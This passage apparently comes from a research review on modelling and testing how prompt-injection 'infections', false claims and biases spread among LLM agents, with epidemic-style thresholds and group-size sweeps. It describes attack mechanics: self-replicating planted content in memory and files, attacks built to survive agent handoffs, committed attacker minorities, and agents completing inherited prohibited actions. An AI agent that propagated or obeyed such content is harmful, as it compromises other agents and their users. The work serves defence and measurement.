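(a + d)/2 + √(((a − d)/2)² + bc)

If a and d are both below 1, it exceeds 1 exactly when bc is greater than (1 − a)(1 − d). In the example, bc is 1.6 and (1 − a)(1 − d) is 1.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives a less extreme example with invented numbers. One type of agent can write to shared memory, and the other is more isolated but reads some of what the first type writes. Both within-type figures, a and d, are below 1, but bc (0.220) exceeds (1 − a)(1 − d) (0.1375), so the spectral radius is 1.092. Testing each type separately would have suggested that both were safe. Small studies in which every agent has the same role cannot measure b and c.

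A published spectral radius above 1 doesn't always mean that something will spread. In *Contagion Networks*, Liu (2026) measured how far three agents shifted one another's preferred ways of answering questions when they judged one another's work. Liu set the diagonal entries of the resulting matrix to 1 to represent each agent keeping its own preference. The spectral radius therefore starts at 1, and mutual influence of any strength pushes it higher. It was 1.002 for a chain in which the preference faded out. Liu acknowledges that the distance above 1 is what matters here, and that removing the diagonal would give a more conventional threshold.

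### Whether more links mean more messages

We have assumed so far that an agent with more neighbours has a larger fan-out. This holds if the agent sends each neighbour as many messages as before. If it sends a fixed total number of messages, adding neighbours only reduces how many each one receives.

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, calculate R for both cases, using a model in which an agent exposed to a false claim adopts it with probability q. If all agents have the same number of neighbours and each link carries a fixed average of τ (tau) exposures while the sender believes the claim, then R = q × τ × (number of neighbours). If each sender has a total budget of b exposures to divide among its neighbours, then R = q × b for any network topology.

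In an example with 32 agents and q = 1/3, increasing the number of neighbours from 16 to 30 while τ stays at 0.12 raises R from 0.64 to 1.20. In simulations, the share of runs in which at least seven agents adopted the claim rose from 4.6% to 19.6%. With a budget of 1.8 exposures, R stays at 0.6 for any number of neighbours.

Topology still has some effect under a fixed budget. When q was 2/3, R was 1.2 at every density, but the share of runs with an outbreak varied between 16% and 28%. An outbreak is therefore possible but unlikely when R is slightly above 1.

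The channel determines which case applies. An agent that writes to colleagues one at a time, under a limit on cost or time, is close to the fixed-budget case. A forum post takes the same effort to write for 50 readers as for 500, so limiting the number of posts doesn't stop the fan-out from growing with the forum.

Agents also use their links to check one another, so cutting links can make them less accurate. Niu and colleagues calculated that if opinions are independent and each is correct 65% of the time, an agent must combine its own with those of 16 neighbours by majority vote to be right 90% of the time. With τ at 0.12 and q at 1/3, R stays below 1 with up to 24 neighbours, so an agent can have the 16 it needs. With q at 2/3, the limit is 12 neighbours, and no network of 32 agents can both keep R below 1 and reach 90% accuracy. Agents built on the same model tend to share mistakes, so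 they would probably need more neighbours to reach the same accuracy, if they could reach it at all.

The same paper includes a test with six agents running on grok-4.3. One agent started with a false claim, and Niu and colleagues counted how many neighbours adopted it. The average was 0.67 with two neighbours, 1.33 with four and 1.67 with five. In each case, one third of the exposed neighbours adopted the claim on average, as R = k × p predicts for a constant p.

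Niu and colleagues labelled the false report as 80% reliable and gave each of the six agents private information labelled between 74% and 90% reliable. The model followed the source with the higher label in all 420 decisions, and only two of the six agents had private information labelled below 80%, so the one-third rate followed from the choice of labels. The test shows what happens when p stays constant as links are added, but it gives no evidence that p would stay constant if agents had to judge a claim for themselves.

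With all six agents linked, the average of 1.67 was above the threshold, yet the claim never spread beyond the first generation because the first agent had already reached all the others and each decided only once. A second exposure would probably have changed little, since the agents that rejected the claim had a fixed reason to do so. Any per-contact rate is therefore ambiguous. A p of one third can mean that every agent gives in to one contact in three, or that a third of the agents always give in and the rest never do. Repeated contact eventually compromises nearly every agent in the first case, but only a third of them in the second. A tester can distinguish the two cases by exposing the same agents several times.

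### Why one-step results do not give R

Many safety tests measure one step, in which an agent receives something harmful and the testers record what it does. The resulting rate is not necessarily p. Wu and colleagues give agents a half-finished task in which an earlier agent was about to do something prohibited, and tell them to continue. Across four model set-ups, agents carried out the prohibited action in 40–95% of cases, compared with 0–5% on ordinary tasks.

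Wu and colleagues warn against estimating R by multiplying the per-contact rate by the number of contacts. At a rate of 40%, that calculation would put R above 1 with three contacts. In their model, R is the number of handoffs an agent makes while misbehaving, multiplied by the chance that each recipient adopts the behaviour and becomes a source itself. Their test measured neither the number of handoffs nor how long the misbehaviour lasts. It recorded whether the recipient carried out the action but not whether it passed the plan on, and an agent that does serious harm without passing the plan on has an R of zero.

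They add that limited capacity, repeated contacts and shared causes of failure can all change the threshold. They conclude that R has to be estimated in the deployed system, using records of which agent read what and what it did next.

The rate also depends on how a harmful request arrives. DeepSeek-v4-flash carried out 40% of the harmful actions when a user asked for them directly, and 85% when it inherited them as unfinished work. A refusal rate from ordinary single-agent testing may therefore be a poor substitute for p between agents.

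Fan-out can be just as easy to get wrong. Wu and colleagues examined public software for running agents on separate test tasks and found that agents meant to be isolated could reach one another. In one package, a program in one container (a sealed-off environment for running software) could read data from another container over a shared default network. Anyone who took k from the intended design would have set it to zero. Wu and colleagues showed that the path existed, but not that agents would find and use it.

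### Fitting the model to a five-agent test

Another approach is to estimate the rates from the whole course of a small outbreak, as Xie and colleagues did with their five-agent, five-round codeword test. They estimated β (beta), the chance that a link passes the codeword on in one round, and δ (delta), the chance that an agent drops it. Their condition for early growth is β × ρ(A) > δ, where ρ(A) is the spectral radius of the matrix of links. The fitted curves followed the observed ones closely.

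However, the estimates do not transfer well. If β described the agents alone, it should have been similar in every topology, but it was 0.92 in the chain, 0.67 in the star and 0.37 in the complete graph. In logs of realistic attacks, it also differed between the two star frameworks, at 0.22 for CrewAI and 0.47 for LangGraph. Applying the complete graph's β to a chain would have understated the rate by a factor of 2.5, even with only five agents.

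Recovery was even harder to estimate. The fitted δ was between 0 and 0.025, and agents have few chances in five rounds to drop the codeword before a neighbour repeats it. Dividing by such a small δ makes the ratio unstable. For the complete graph, β × ρ(A)/δ is about 59, but it would be 99 if δ were 0.015 and 42 if δ were 0.035. Xie and colleagues recommend checking the inequality instead when δ is close to zero, and say that the ratio is not a calibrated predictor of risk.

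The inequality can miss spread through a one-way chain. No message in such a chain can return to an agent that has already sent it, so the spectral radius is zero and the condition for growth fails. Yet 92% of the agents in the chain had the codeword by the end. The spectral radius measures whether an infection can keep spreading around loops, but in a pipeline without loops, an error can still affect every agent by passing through once. A forecast for such a pipeline should multiply the chances of transmission along each path. With β at 0.92, an error has a 72% chance of crossing four links in four rounds, and a much smaller chance of crossing 299 links without a break.

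## Checking the forecast against outbreaks among tens to thousands of agents

A forecast with a constant R makes two predictions that can be tested against real outbreaks. Infections should multiply at first and then level off, in the S-shaped curve called logistic growth. Because early growth multiplies, a network a thousand times larger should also take only a fixed number of extra rounds to infect.

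Checking these predictions requires running agents that use a language model to read and write messages. AgentWorm's 40,000 agents existed only in an equation. Other researchers have run outbreaks among tens of agents or more, and in one case about a million.

### Agents that meet at random

In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built each agent on LLaVA-1.5, a small model that can read images, and gave it a short chat history and an album of ten pictures. In each round, they randomly split the agents into questioners and answerers and paired them. Each questioner chose a picture from its album, asked about it and passed it to its partner. Gu and colleagues had altered one picture so that agents tended to choose it and respond with a harmful sentence.

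This setup matches the SIS model with half a contact per round, because only questioners pass pictures on. An agent recovers when it loses the picture from its album. With i again the infected share, p the per-contact rate and γ the recovery rate, i changes in each round by

p × i × (1 − i)/2 − γ × i

which makes R equal to p/(2γ).

If every contact succeeds and no agent recovers, the infected share grows by half in each early round. Starting from one carrier among 256 agents, the equation gives 83% infected at round 16. Gu and colleagues measured 81–91%, depending on how they altered the picture and how varied the conversations were. They then ran groups of 16,384, 131,072 and 1,048,576 agents, each starting with one carrier per 1,024 agents. At round 22 the equation gives 96%, and the measured shares were 95.0%, 96.0% and 96.2%, respectively.

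All of these agents ran on the model itself, and 32 rounds with a million of them took eight A100 graphics processors nearly a month. According to the paper's account of the experiment, it began with 1,024 infected agents to save computing, although the opening figure describes only one. The experiment therefore does not show one agent infecting a million. Growing from one carrier to 1,024 would take about 17 more rounds at the same rate. The largest group that Gu and colleagues describe starting from one carrier had 1,024 agents. They also compared the equation with 16,384 agents simulated by random numbers alone, which tests the algebra but not how language models behave.

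The equation fits closely partly because Gu and colleagues imposed the random pairing it assumes and tailored the picture to the model that every agent used, so nearly every contact succeeded. When they altered the picture less, some runs failed in an unexpected way. The picture kept spreading, but as the conversations changed, the agents carrying it stopped producing the exact harmful sentence. AgentWorm's trials showed a similar difference between passing an attack on and carrying it out.

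Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* (2024) infected agents through text instead of pictures. Between 10 and 50 GPT-4o agents talked in random pairs, with one infected at the start. The infection reached every agent in 4.7 turns with 10 agents, 6.3 with 20 and about 10.7 with 50. It spread quickly at first and then slowed, as the logistic curve predicts.

Lee and Tiwari conclude that infection spreads more efficiently in larger groups, because the number of turns divided by the number of agents fell from 47% to 21%. That ratio falls whenever the number of turns grows less than proportionally with group size, so it is weak evidence for any particular growth law. A straight line fits the data at least as well as a logarithm. Going from 10 to 20 agents added 1.6 turns and going from 20 to 40 added about 3.4, whereas a logarithm would have added the same number both times. The two fits give similar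 results at 50 agents, but at 5,000 a straight line through the smallest and largest groups gives about 750 turns and a logarithmic curve gives 28.

The outbreak also depended on how the agents' memory worked. Each agent recalled only three memories at a time, chosen partly by how important the model rated them. A version of the attack that raised its own importance rating spread to every agent, while a version that didn't died out after about three turns. Agents had the same pattern of contacts in both cases but stayed infectious longer in the first.

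In *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities*, Ju, Wang and colleagues (2024) edited a false fact into one agent's parameters and had it talk with other agents in a chatroom. The default setup was five agents and three rounds. The other agents gradually accepted the false fact more often as the number of turns increased. Because every agent could read every message, this increase reflects repeated exposure to a claim they had all already seen, and R can't be estimated from it. Separate tests on single agents show how much p can depend on wording. Vicuna 7B accepted 48% of false facts when Ju and colleagues simply stated them, and 87% when they added invented evidence.

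### Thirty assistants that share files

*Share-Borne AI Virus*, from September 2026, replaces random pairing with a setup closer to office work. Each agent is a personal assistant that has a private memory and acts only on its own user's requests. Assistants cannot message one another. Infection passes when an assistant reads a tampered file, stores the planted content in memory and later reproduces it in a file that another user's assistant reads.

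The researchers first ran 36 workflows of 3 to 12 assistants, each starting with one tampered file. They then built three workflows of 30 assistants, with about 190 tasks, up to 60 time steps and three tampered files at the start. They ran each large workflow once with each of four models, for a total of 12 runs.

| Model | Adopts content after reading an infected file | Reach, 3–12 assistants | Reach, 30 assistants | R if infected by step 15 | R if infected in steps 16–30 |
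|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69% | 38% | 60–80% | 1.32 | 0.94 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 76% | 47% | 77–97% | 2.12 | 0.41 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 85% | 90–100% | 1.57 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 98% | 90–100% | 1.59 | 0.68 |

The number of infected assistants rose roughly linearly, by about one every two time steps, although with R above 1 it should have accelerated. The next table compares the two patterns, starting with three infected assistants and using the average early R of 1.66 and the median delay of ten steps between an assistant's infection and the infections it caused. The third column leaves out contacts with assistants that were already infected.

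| Time step | Infected, constant R | Infected, constant R without wasted contacts | Infected, one every two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| 20 | 16 | 13 | 13 |
| 30 | 30 | 18 | 18 |
| 40 | 53 | 22 | 23 |
| 50 | 91 | 23 | 28 |

The constant-R forecast predicts that all 30 assistants will be infected by step 30, after which its count of infected assistants exceeds the size of the group. The straight line reaches 30 at step 54.

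Most assistants still caught the infection eventually because it was permanent. The researchers followed 1,473 infected assistants for 15 steps and found no measurable fading of the planted content, and infected files stayed in circulation. If no agent recovers, a slow infection can eventually reach as many agents as a fast one, so high final reach is not evidence that a forecast had the speed right. The gap between the constant-R and straight-line estimates also widens as the network grows. For 300 assistants, a constant R gives about 73 steps to full infection, while the straight line gives almost 600.

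### Scarce contacts or too few targets

*Share-Borne AI Virus* offers two explanations for the straight line: contacts were scarce, and uninfected assistants ran out. Assistants usually adopted the content once they read an infected file, but in the smaller workflows only 18–55% of the files that uninfected assistants read were infected, depending on the model. Counting every file read as a contact would have overestimated the spread by a factor of two to five.

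A group of 30 is too small to distinguish the two. In the table above, leaving out wasted contacts is enough to make the exponential curve nearly straight up to step 40. This correction is rough because the measured R already reflects some wasted contacts, but it shows that growth that looks linear in a small group can be exponential in a large one.

The two explanations give different forecasts for 300 assistants. If only a lack of targets limited the infection, growth would stay exponential for longer in a larger group. If a lack of contacts limited it, the outcome depends on how many more files people exchange. The 30-assistant workflows averaged about three tasks per time step across the whole group and never had more than eight. A platform with ten times as many assistants and tasks could see up to ten times as many new infections per step. The rate of one new infection every two steps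 depends on the task schedule as much as on the models, so it shouldn't be applied to larger groups.

The infection also spread unevenly, which the average R doesn't show. Across the 12 runs, 53% of infected assistants infected no others, and the most prolific 20% caused 69% of transmissions. One assistant that infected 19 others accounts for much of Kimi-K2.6's early R of 2.12. In a DeepSeek-V4-Pro run, one file written at step 5 directly infected 14 assistants over the next 41 steps.

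### Weakening over several hops

Content can weaken as agents summarise and reword it, but this effect was largely absent from the 30-assistant runs because infected assistants sent their files through an outside service run by the attacker, which inserted a fresh copy of the attack each time.

The researchers also tested a version without the service, on DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 30 of the smaller workflows. This version infected a first assistant in 38% of runs, then spread to a second in 30% of runs, a third in 12% and a fourth in 5%. If every later step had succeeded as often as the step from the first assistant to the second, 19% of runs would have reached a fourth. Some chains stopped only because the run ended, but after correcting for that, the share still fell from 35% at the second assistant to 18% at the third.

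Omission disrupted the content's spread more than rewording did. Assistants holding the content left it out of 32% of the files they wrote at the first hop and about 65% at the second and third. The later figures are based on few cases, since only 14 infected files remained at the second hop and five at the third. Of the copies that survived, 72–80% repeated word for word the instruction to pass the content on.

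Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Trust Your Upstream*, put weakening into a formula. Each agent has a contamination value between 0 (clean) and 1 (fully contaminated), which changes at each step according to the agents it reads:

influence = (average contamination of the agents it reads)^a

new value = old value + (1 − old value) × influence

Because the exponent a is greater than 1, weak contamination has a less than proportional effect. Suppose one agent reads a fully contaminated agent and a clean one, and a second agent reads the first and another clean one. With a at 1.4, the value in Liang and colleagues' illustration, the first agent's contamination is 0.38 after one step and the second's is 0.10 a step later. With a at 1, the values would be 0.50 and 0.25. When a is above 1, a rate measured over one hop would therefore overstate how much contamination arrives after two.

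In this model, however, weakening only delays contamination. An agent's contamination value never falls, so if the source stays contaminated, the first agent's value rises from 0.38 to 0.61 and then 0.76. Real agents can drop the content, as the assistants did when they left it out of their files. Liang and colleagues use the model to choose a route for an attack, an easier task than forecasting how many agents it will reach.

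In their tests, a malicious pop-up succeeded against single agents in up to 77% of trials but never made any of three multi-agent frameworks carry out a harmful action. These results are not fully comparable, because the single-agent trials counted lesser failures such as clicking the pop-up. But in the one case they traced, the web-browsing agent took in the instruction and the agents after it never received it. When Liang and colleagues designed the content to survive being passed between agents, it succeeded in 40–78% of attempts. How quickly an attack weakens therefore depends on the attacker as well as on the agents.

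### Agents that resist and partners that repeat

In the 30-assistant runs of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 42 of 360 assistants were never infected. Of these, 25 never read a file known to be infected. The other 17 read at least one without adopting its content, and 15 of them ran on GPT-5.6 Luna.

One assistant read six infected versions without becoming infected. If the reads were independent, the chance of this would be less than one in a thousand, even at Luna's adoption rate of 69%, the lowest of the four. The reads may not have been independent, since an assistant can reject several versions of a file for the same reason. Still, the case suggests that some assistants resist consistently while others on the same model are infected on first exposure. Among infected assistants that did not start with a tampered file, 90% had read no known infected file before the one that infected them.

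Repeated contact with the same partners also slows spread. Under random pairing, an infected agent keeps meeting new targets, but each assistant in the large workflows could exchange files with only three to nine others. Suppose an infected agent makes 20 contacts, each with a 30% chance of infection, so R = k × p gives 6. If it spreads those contacts evenly over five partners, it contacts each one four times, with a 76% chance of infecting them. One of the five probably infected it, which leaves four to infect and about three new infections instead of six.

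None of these experiments isolated this effect. In the smaller workflows, measures such as the number of partners barely correlated with the share of assistants infected. This is only limited reassurance about larger networks, because in groups of at most 12, every assistant was within reach of the first tampered file.

### Runs that stop too soon

Short runs have the opposite effect and make an infection look less persistent than it is. In the workflows of 3 to 12 assistants, 65 of 69 DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs ended either with everyone infected or within three steps of the infection reaching its deepest hop, so more time or more assistants might have taken it further. The infection reached a fourth hop in 76% of runs, but after correcting for early endings, the researchers estimate that it would have reached a seventh in 85%.

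A pause can also look like the end of an outbreak if the run stops during it. In one 30-assistant run, infections descending from one tampered file stopped for 23 steps, then resumed and reached five more assistants through files still in circulation. The values of R for assistants infected in steps 16–30 are also somewhat too low, because these assistants had less time to infect others before the run ended.

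### Which predictions held

The forecast was most accurate for final reach. With no recovery, the model predicts that every assistant is eventually infected, and this was close to true for GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the 30-assistant runs. The AI models also ranked in broadly the same order in small and large workflows, but the percentages changed. Luna's reach rose from 38% to 60–80%, though some of that rise may come from starting with three tampered files instead of one. Because the researchers designed the large workflows so that outbreaks would not die out, the results can't be used to estimate how often an outbreak would fail to take hold.

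The small workflows predicted infection depth in the large ones reasonably well once the researchers had corrected for early endings. In the small workflows, an infection had an estimated 98% chance of continuing from one hop to the next with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 93% with GPT-OSS-120B. These rates imply long chains, and the deepest chains for these two models in the large workflows reached seven or eight hops. The deepest chains for the other two models ranged from three to eight hops. This is a lenient test because a larger group contains more chains and only the deepest one counts. It also applies only to content that something restores at each hop.

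The forecasts of speed held only where the experimenters had made contact between agents random. When contacts depended on people's work, even a correctly measured early R gave the wrong growth curve within 20 to 30 steps. Forecasting speed in a deployed network requires a record of how often its agents read one another's output and how that rate changes as the network grows.

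## Testing the same system at several group sizes

In a size sweep, a tester runs the same system with, for example, 3, 10, 30 and 100 agents and checks for the same type of failure at each size, instead of calculating what a larger group would do.

Testers should change only the number of agents and, where possible, keep everything else the same, including the model, the instructions and the number of turns each agent gets. If only one agent acts at each step, larger groups need more steps to give each agent the same number of turns. When every agent reads every other agent's messages, a larger group also means a longer prompt, which may itself change the agents' behaviour, so testers should record how much each agent reads at each group size.

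### The naming game

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, tested groups ranging from two to around 10,000 agents. They used the naming game, a standard model of how a group settles on a shared word with nobody in charge. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words without seeing the other's pick. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent then sees its partner's pick and has a memory of its last five encounters. The prompt tells agents to maximise their own points and doesn't mention that they belong to a group.

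Both words earn the same points, so an unbiased group should settle on each about half the time. Flint and colleagues measured how far groups departed from this even split, using eleven word pairs such as {her, his} and {short, tall} and four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and Qwen QwQ-32B). They stress that this bias is a gap between individual and group preferences, which is different from a conflict with human values.

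In groups of 24, interaction sometimes strengthened or reversed a preference that single agents already had, and sometimes created one where they had none. When the choice was between "her" and "his", single agents of all four models had nearly identical tendencies, but groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his".

### Replacing the model with a table

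Running a language model for thousands of agents, and repeating each run 1,000 times, would cost too much, so Flint and colleagues used a surrogate policy, a table of the model's probability of choosing each word given each possible memory. An encounter has four possible combinations of the agent's word and its partner's, and an agent remembers up to five encounters, so there are 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible memories. They prompted the model with each memory and recorded the probability it assigned to each word. A simulated agent looks up its current memory in the table and picks a word at random with those probabilities.

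The supplement to an earlier version, Flint and colleagues (2025), describes two checks. In the first, they tested Phi-4 on {his, her} with all 64 possible memories of three encounters, 1,000 times each. The answers differed significantly from the table for four memories, and chance alone would produce about three. In the second, they ran whole groups of live agents at several sizes for three combinations of model and word pair, and the results closely matched the simulations. The second check is less precise because each live result came from 50 runs, or 20 for Llama. A rate near 50% therefore has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, or 22 for Llama.

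The same table works for every group size because the prompt doesn't depend on group size. The method also requires that agents remember very little. If they remembered ten encounters, the table would need about 1.4 million entries, and agents that exchange free text have far too many possible memories to list. Flint and colleagues also tested a version in which agents added short justifications for their choices. Bias still arose and grew with group size, but the computation required limited how many sizes and runs they could try.

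### Larger groups became more predictable

For every model and word pair, the chance that a group settled on its favoured word rose with size until, among groups that reached agreement, the outcome was certain. With GPT-4o and {White, African}, "African" won 59.9% of runs with 3 agents, 72.0% with 10, 98.1% with 100 and 100% with 1,000. (The 2025 version gives 62.6% for three agents.)

Chance stops affecting the outcome at a critical group size, which was 2 for Llama and {short, tall} and about 10,000 for Qwen and {Black, White}. Andrea Baronchelli, the senior author, said in a release from City St George's, University of London, that "there is no single number at which the change happens". Individual preferences didn't predict the critical size well. Single Qwen agents had no preference in any of the pairs, yet the bias of medium-sized Qwen groups varied from pair to pair.

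Group size matters because random leads shrink as groups grow. If agents choose between two words by coin toss, the share picking a given word typically differs from one half by about 16 percentage points among 10 agents, 5 among 100 and 1.6 among 1,000. An early lead can decide the outcome within a few rounds in a small group, but in a large one it is too small to overcome even a slight pull towards the other word.

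Repeating a small test more often doesn't correct for the effect of group size. Thousands of three-agent runs would confirm that "White" wins 40% of the time, but "White" never won with 1,000 agents.

In one case, single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". Testing only groups of two to five agents would have missed this reversal. For two other word pairs, {old, young} and {less, more}, small groups of Llama agents always reached agreement, but beyond a certain size, groups agreed less often and instead stayed mixed.

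### Predicting very large groups from the table

In an infinitely large group, chance averages out and an equation can describe what happens. Flint and colleagues use this mean-field equation:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i × x_j × P_k(i, j)

Here x_k is the share of agents whose memory is k, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The first term subtracts agents that had memory k, because each encounter rewrites an agent's memory. The second adds up every kind of encounter that produces memory k, weighted by how often two random agents have memories i and j. The surrogate table supplies all the probabilities, so the calculation doesn't require running a large group.

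A simplified game, in which agents remember only their last encounter, shows how the equation can contradict a small test. Suppose agents always repeat a word that matched. On their first turn they choose word A 60% of the time, but after any mismatch they choose it only 45% of the time. If s is the share of choices that are A, the equation reduces to

ds/dt = (2 × 0.45 − 1) × s × (1 − s) = −0.1 × s × (1 − s)

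This is negative as long as both words are in use, so A dies out in a very large group despite its 60% start. In a group of two, the agents match on A at once in 36% of runs and on B in 16%. In the remaining 48% they keep trying, and A wins 40% of those runs. A therefore wins 55% of runs with two agents and none in a very large group, although every agent follows the same rule in both.

The equation also shows whether an agreement is stable, meaning that a little dissent dies out. For Llama and {less, more}, agreement on either word is unstable, which explains why large groups stayed mixed. For GPT-4o, Flint and colleagues found that agreement on either word was stable in all eleven pairs. For example, a large GPT-4o group that starts with empty memories always settles on "African", but one that already uses "White" would keep it. The outcome therefore depends on where the group starts, which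 a test that always begins with fresh agents can't reveal.

The equation doesn't include group size (N), so it can't be used to work out how large a group must be before its predictions hold. Flint and colleagues found the critical sizes by simulation. The equation also assumes a well-mixed population of agents that all run on one model, and restricting which agents can meet may change the result.

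### When every agent sees the whole group

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) found that larger groups can have more trouble agreeing. They tested groups of up to 1,000 agents choosing between two meaningless labels. At each step, one randomly chosen agent saw a list of everyone else's current choices and chose again. Agents had no memory and no reward for agreeing. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that the results do not show that agents can work together on complex tasks.

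For nine of the ten models, the probability of choosing the first label closely followed an S-shaped curve:

P = ½ × [tanh(β × m) + 1]

The variable m is the first label's lead, from −1 when nobody supports it to 1 when everyone does. The majority force, β, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. At β = 0, they choose either label with equal probability.

The researchers estimated that the largest group that could reach unanimity in a reasonable time was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. However, the timing for 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents comes from a single run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000 agents.

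A limit would exist even if β never changed. When β is 2, an agent that sees everyone else in agreement still dissents 1.8% of the time. A group of 10 therefore averages about 0.2 dissenters and will often be unanimous, while a group of 1,000 averages 18 and almost never will be. The expected number of dissenters in a group of N agents is about one when β = ½ ln N, which is also the threshold that De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia derive. They found that β was lower in larger groups for most models, which lowers the limit further.

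A group that loses unanimity can still mostly agree. With β at 2, about 98% of a very large group supports the same label. A tester will find a critical size when checking whether every agent agrees, but not when checking whether most do.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, used the same procedure with nine models and 100 pairs of real opinions and preferences. They added a term h for the agents' own bias:

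P = ½ × {tanh[β × (m + h)] + 1}

Most of their groups had 50 agents, but for three models and three opinion pairs they also measured the curve at N = 20, 100, 200 and 500. The curve had the same shape at every size, but its parameters changed. As the groups grew, the majority force stayed about the same or rose slightly, and the bias shrank. In the earlier study, the majority force had usually fallen. The two studies used different models and different options, and either difference could explain the discrepancy.

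Small drifts matter near a boundary. A group can stay stuck on an option that its members don't favour if β is above 1 and the size of h is below

√(1 − 1/β) − artanh(√(1 − 1/β))/β

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. Suppose that β is 2 and h is 0.30 with 50 agents. The limit is 0.27, so a group pushed to the wrong option returns to the one it favours. If β is 2.2 and h is 0.25 with 500 agents, the limit is 0.31 and the group stays stuck. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues tested the boundary on 20 opinion pairs per model, starting groups with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side, and it separated the groups that recovered from those that didn't. For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of opinion pairs were on the side where groups can get stuck.

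In a system like this, each agent reads more as the group grows, so testers need to measure the curve again at the intended size. They can do this without a large group by showing a single agent made-up lists of 300 opinions and recording how it responds.

### A fixed number or a fixed share of attackers

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues also added a committed minority of agents that always promote one option, to find the critical mass, the smallest committed share that overturns the group's established choice. In their theory, the critical mass depends on the ratio of committed to regular agents, not on group size. If one committed agent can tip five regular agents, tipping 250 takes 50 committed agents.

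For some opinion pairs, a ratio below 10% was enough, and groups stayed on the new option after the attackers left. For others, no temporary attack had a lasting effect. In one test, 225 committed agents shifted 50 regular agents from renewable to non-renewable energy, but the regular agents switched back after the committed ones left.

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) studies a single attacker that never changes its opinion. In the paper's model, each agent's next opinion mixes its initial belief, its current opinion and a weighted average of its neighbours' opinions. The neighbours' weights add up to one, so giving one neighbour more weight leaves less for the others.

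Let ψ (psi) be the share of a regular agent's final opinion that comes from its neighbours, and w the weight it gives the attacker. In a complete graph, the attacker's share of the group's final average opinion is

1/N + (N − 1)/N × ψw/(1 − ψ(1 − w))

At the hub of a star, where the other agents hear only the attacker, it is 1/N + ψ(N − 1)/N. The table uses ψ = 0.8. The last row combines attackers who promote the same answer into one attacker with their total weight.

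| Attackers | 5 agents | 50 agents | 300 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, at the hub of a star | 84% | 80% | 80% |
| One, at the edge of a star, equal attention | 46% | 5% | 1% |
| One, in a complete graph, equal attention | 60% | 9% | 2% |
| One, in a complete graph, always given 25% of attention | 60% | 51% | 50% |
| One in every five agents, in a complete graph, equal attention | 60% | 56% | 56% |

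Adding regular agents makes the group safer only if there is still just one attacker and its share of attention shrinks. An attacker at the hub, or one persuasive enough to hold a quarter of everyone's attention, keeps most of its influence.

The figures for 50 and 300 agents are theoretical. Abedini and colleagues ran live groups of four, six and eight agents. Attacks generally became less successful as the group grew, but the decline was smaller when the attacker was at the hub. They also fitted the equation to the first rounds of a discussion and used it to predict the last three. On average, the predictions explained 77–97% of the variation in opinions, depending on the model and task. This is good evidence that the equation can forecast later rounds in the same group, but it doesn't test whether the equation can forecast a larger group.

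These results differ from the earlier forecast that adding readers to a shared forum lets one malicious post compromise more agents. The forecast differs because it holds the per-contact rate p constant, whereas in Abedini and colleagues' model each extra agent weakens the attacker's influence. The number of agents that one post compromises rises with group size unless p falls at least as fast as the number of readers grows. If p is 20% with five readers and 2% with 50, the post compromises one agent on average in both groups. If p stays at 20%, it compromises an average of ten of the 50.

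A tester can find out which case applies with only one live agent, by giving it one malicious message among 4, 40 and 299 harmless ones and measuring p each time.

A sweep should also match the way an attacker gains agents. If the attacker has to compromise each one separately, a fixed number of compromised agents is realistic. If a fifth of the agents install the same infected add-on, the attacker has a fixed share at any group size. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues point out that what agents see matters more than how many attackers there are. Ten attackers that each post five times as often as a regular agent can have the influence of 50 that post at the regular rate.

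### Errors without an attacker

Group size also affects how many mistakes agents make when nobody is attacking them. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares ways of organising agents. Groups whose members debated one another's answers reduced errors by 22.7% on average, while groups of agents that worked independently increased them by 4.6%. The best size depended on the model. Performance peaked at seven agents for Gemini 2.0 Flash and then declined, while debating groups of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents peaked at a smaller size.

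Much larger figures also circulate. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) quotes error amplification factors of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for agents under a central coordinator. It defines amplification as the group's failure probability divided by a single agent's. If n agents do separate subtasks, each fails independently with probability p, and any one error spoils the result, the factor is

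(1 − (1 − p)^n)/p

The amplification factor can never exceed the number of agents, n, so a group of seven could amplify errors at most sevenfold. A factor of 17.2 must therefore come from larger groups or measure something else. The factor also changes with group size, so a tester can't carry it over from one size to another. With a per-agent error rate, p, of 1%, it is 4.9 for five agents and 95 for 300.

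Whether extra agents help depends on what they do. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) points out that agents working on different subtasks provide no redundancy. If each agent is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, five agents with separate subtasks produce at least one error in 41% of runs. Five agents that answer the same question and take a majority vote are wrong in 0.9% of runs. Results from a sweep that adds reviewers are therefore weak evidence about a deployment that adds workers with separate subtasks.

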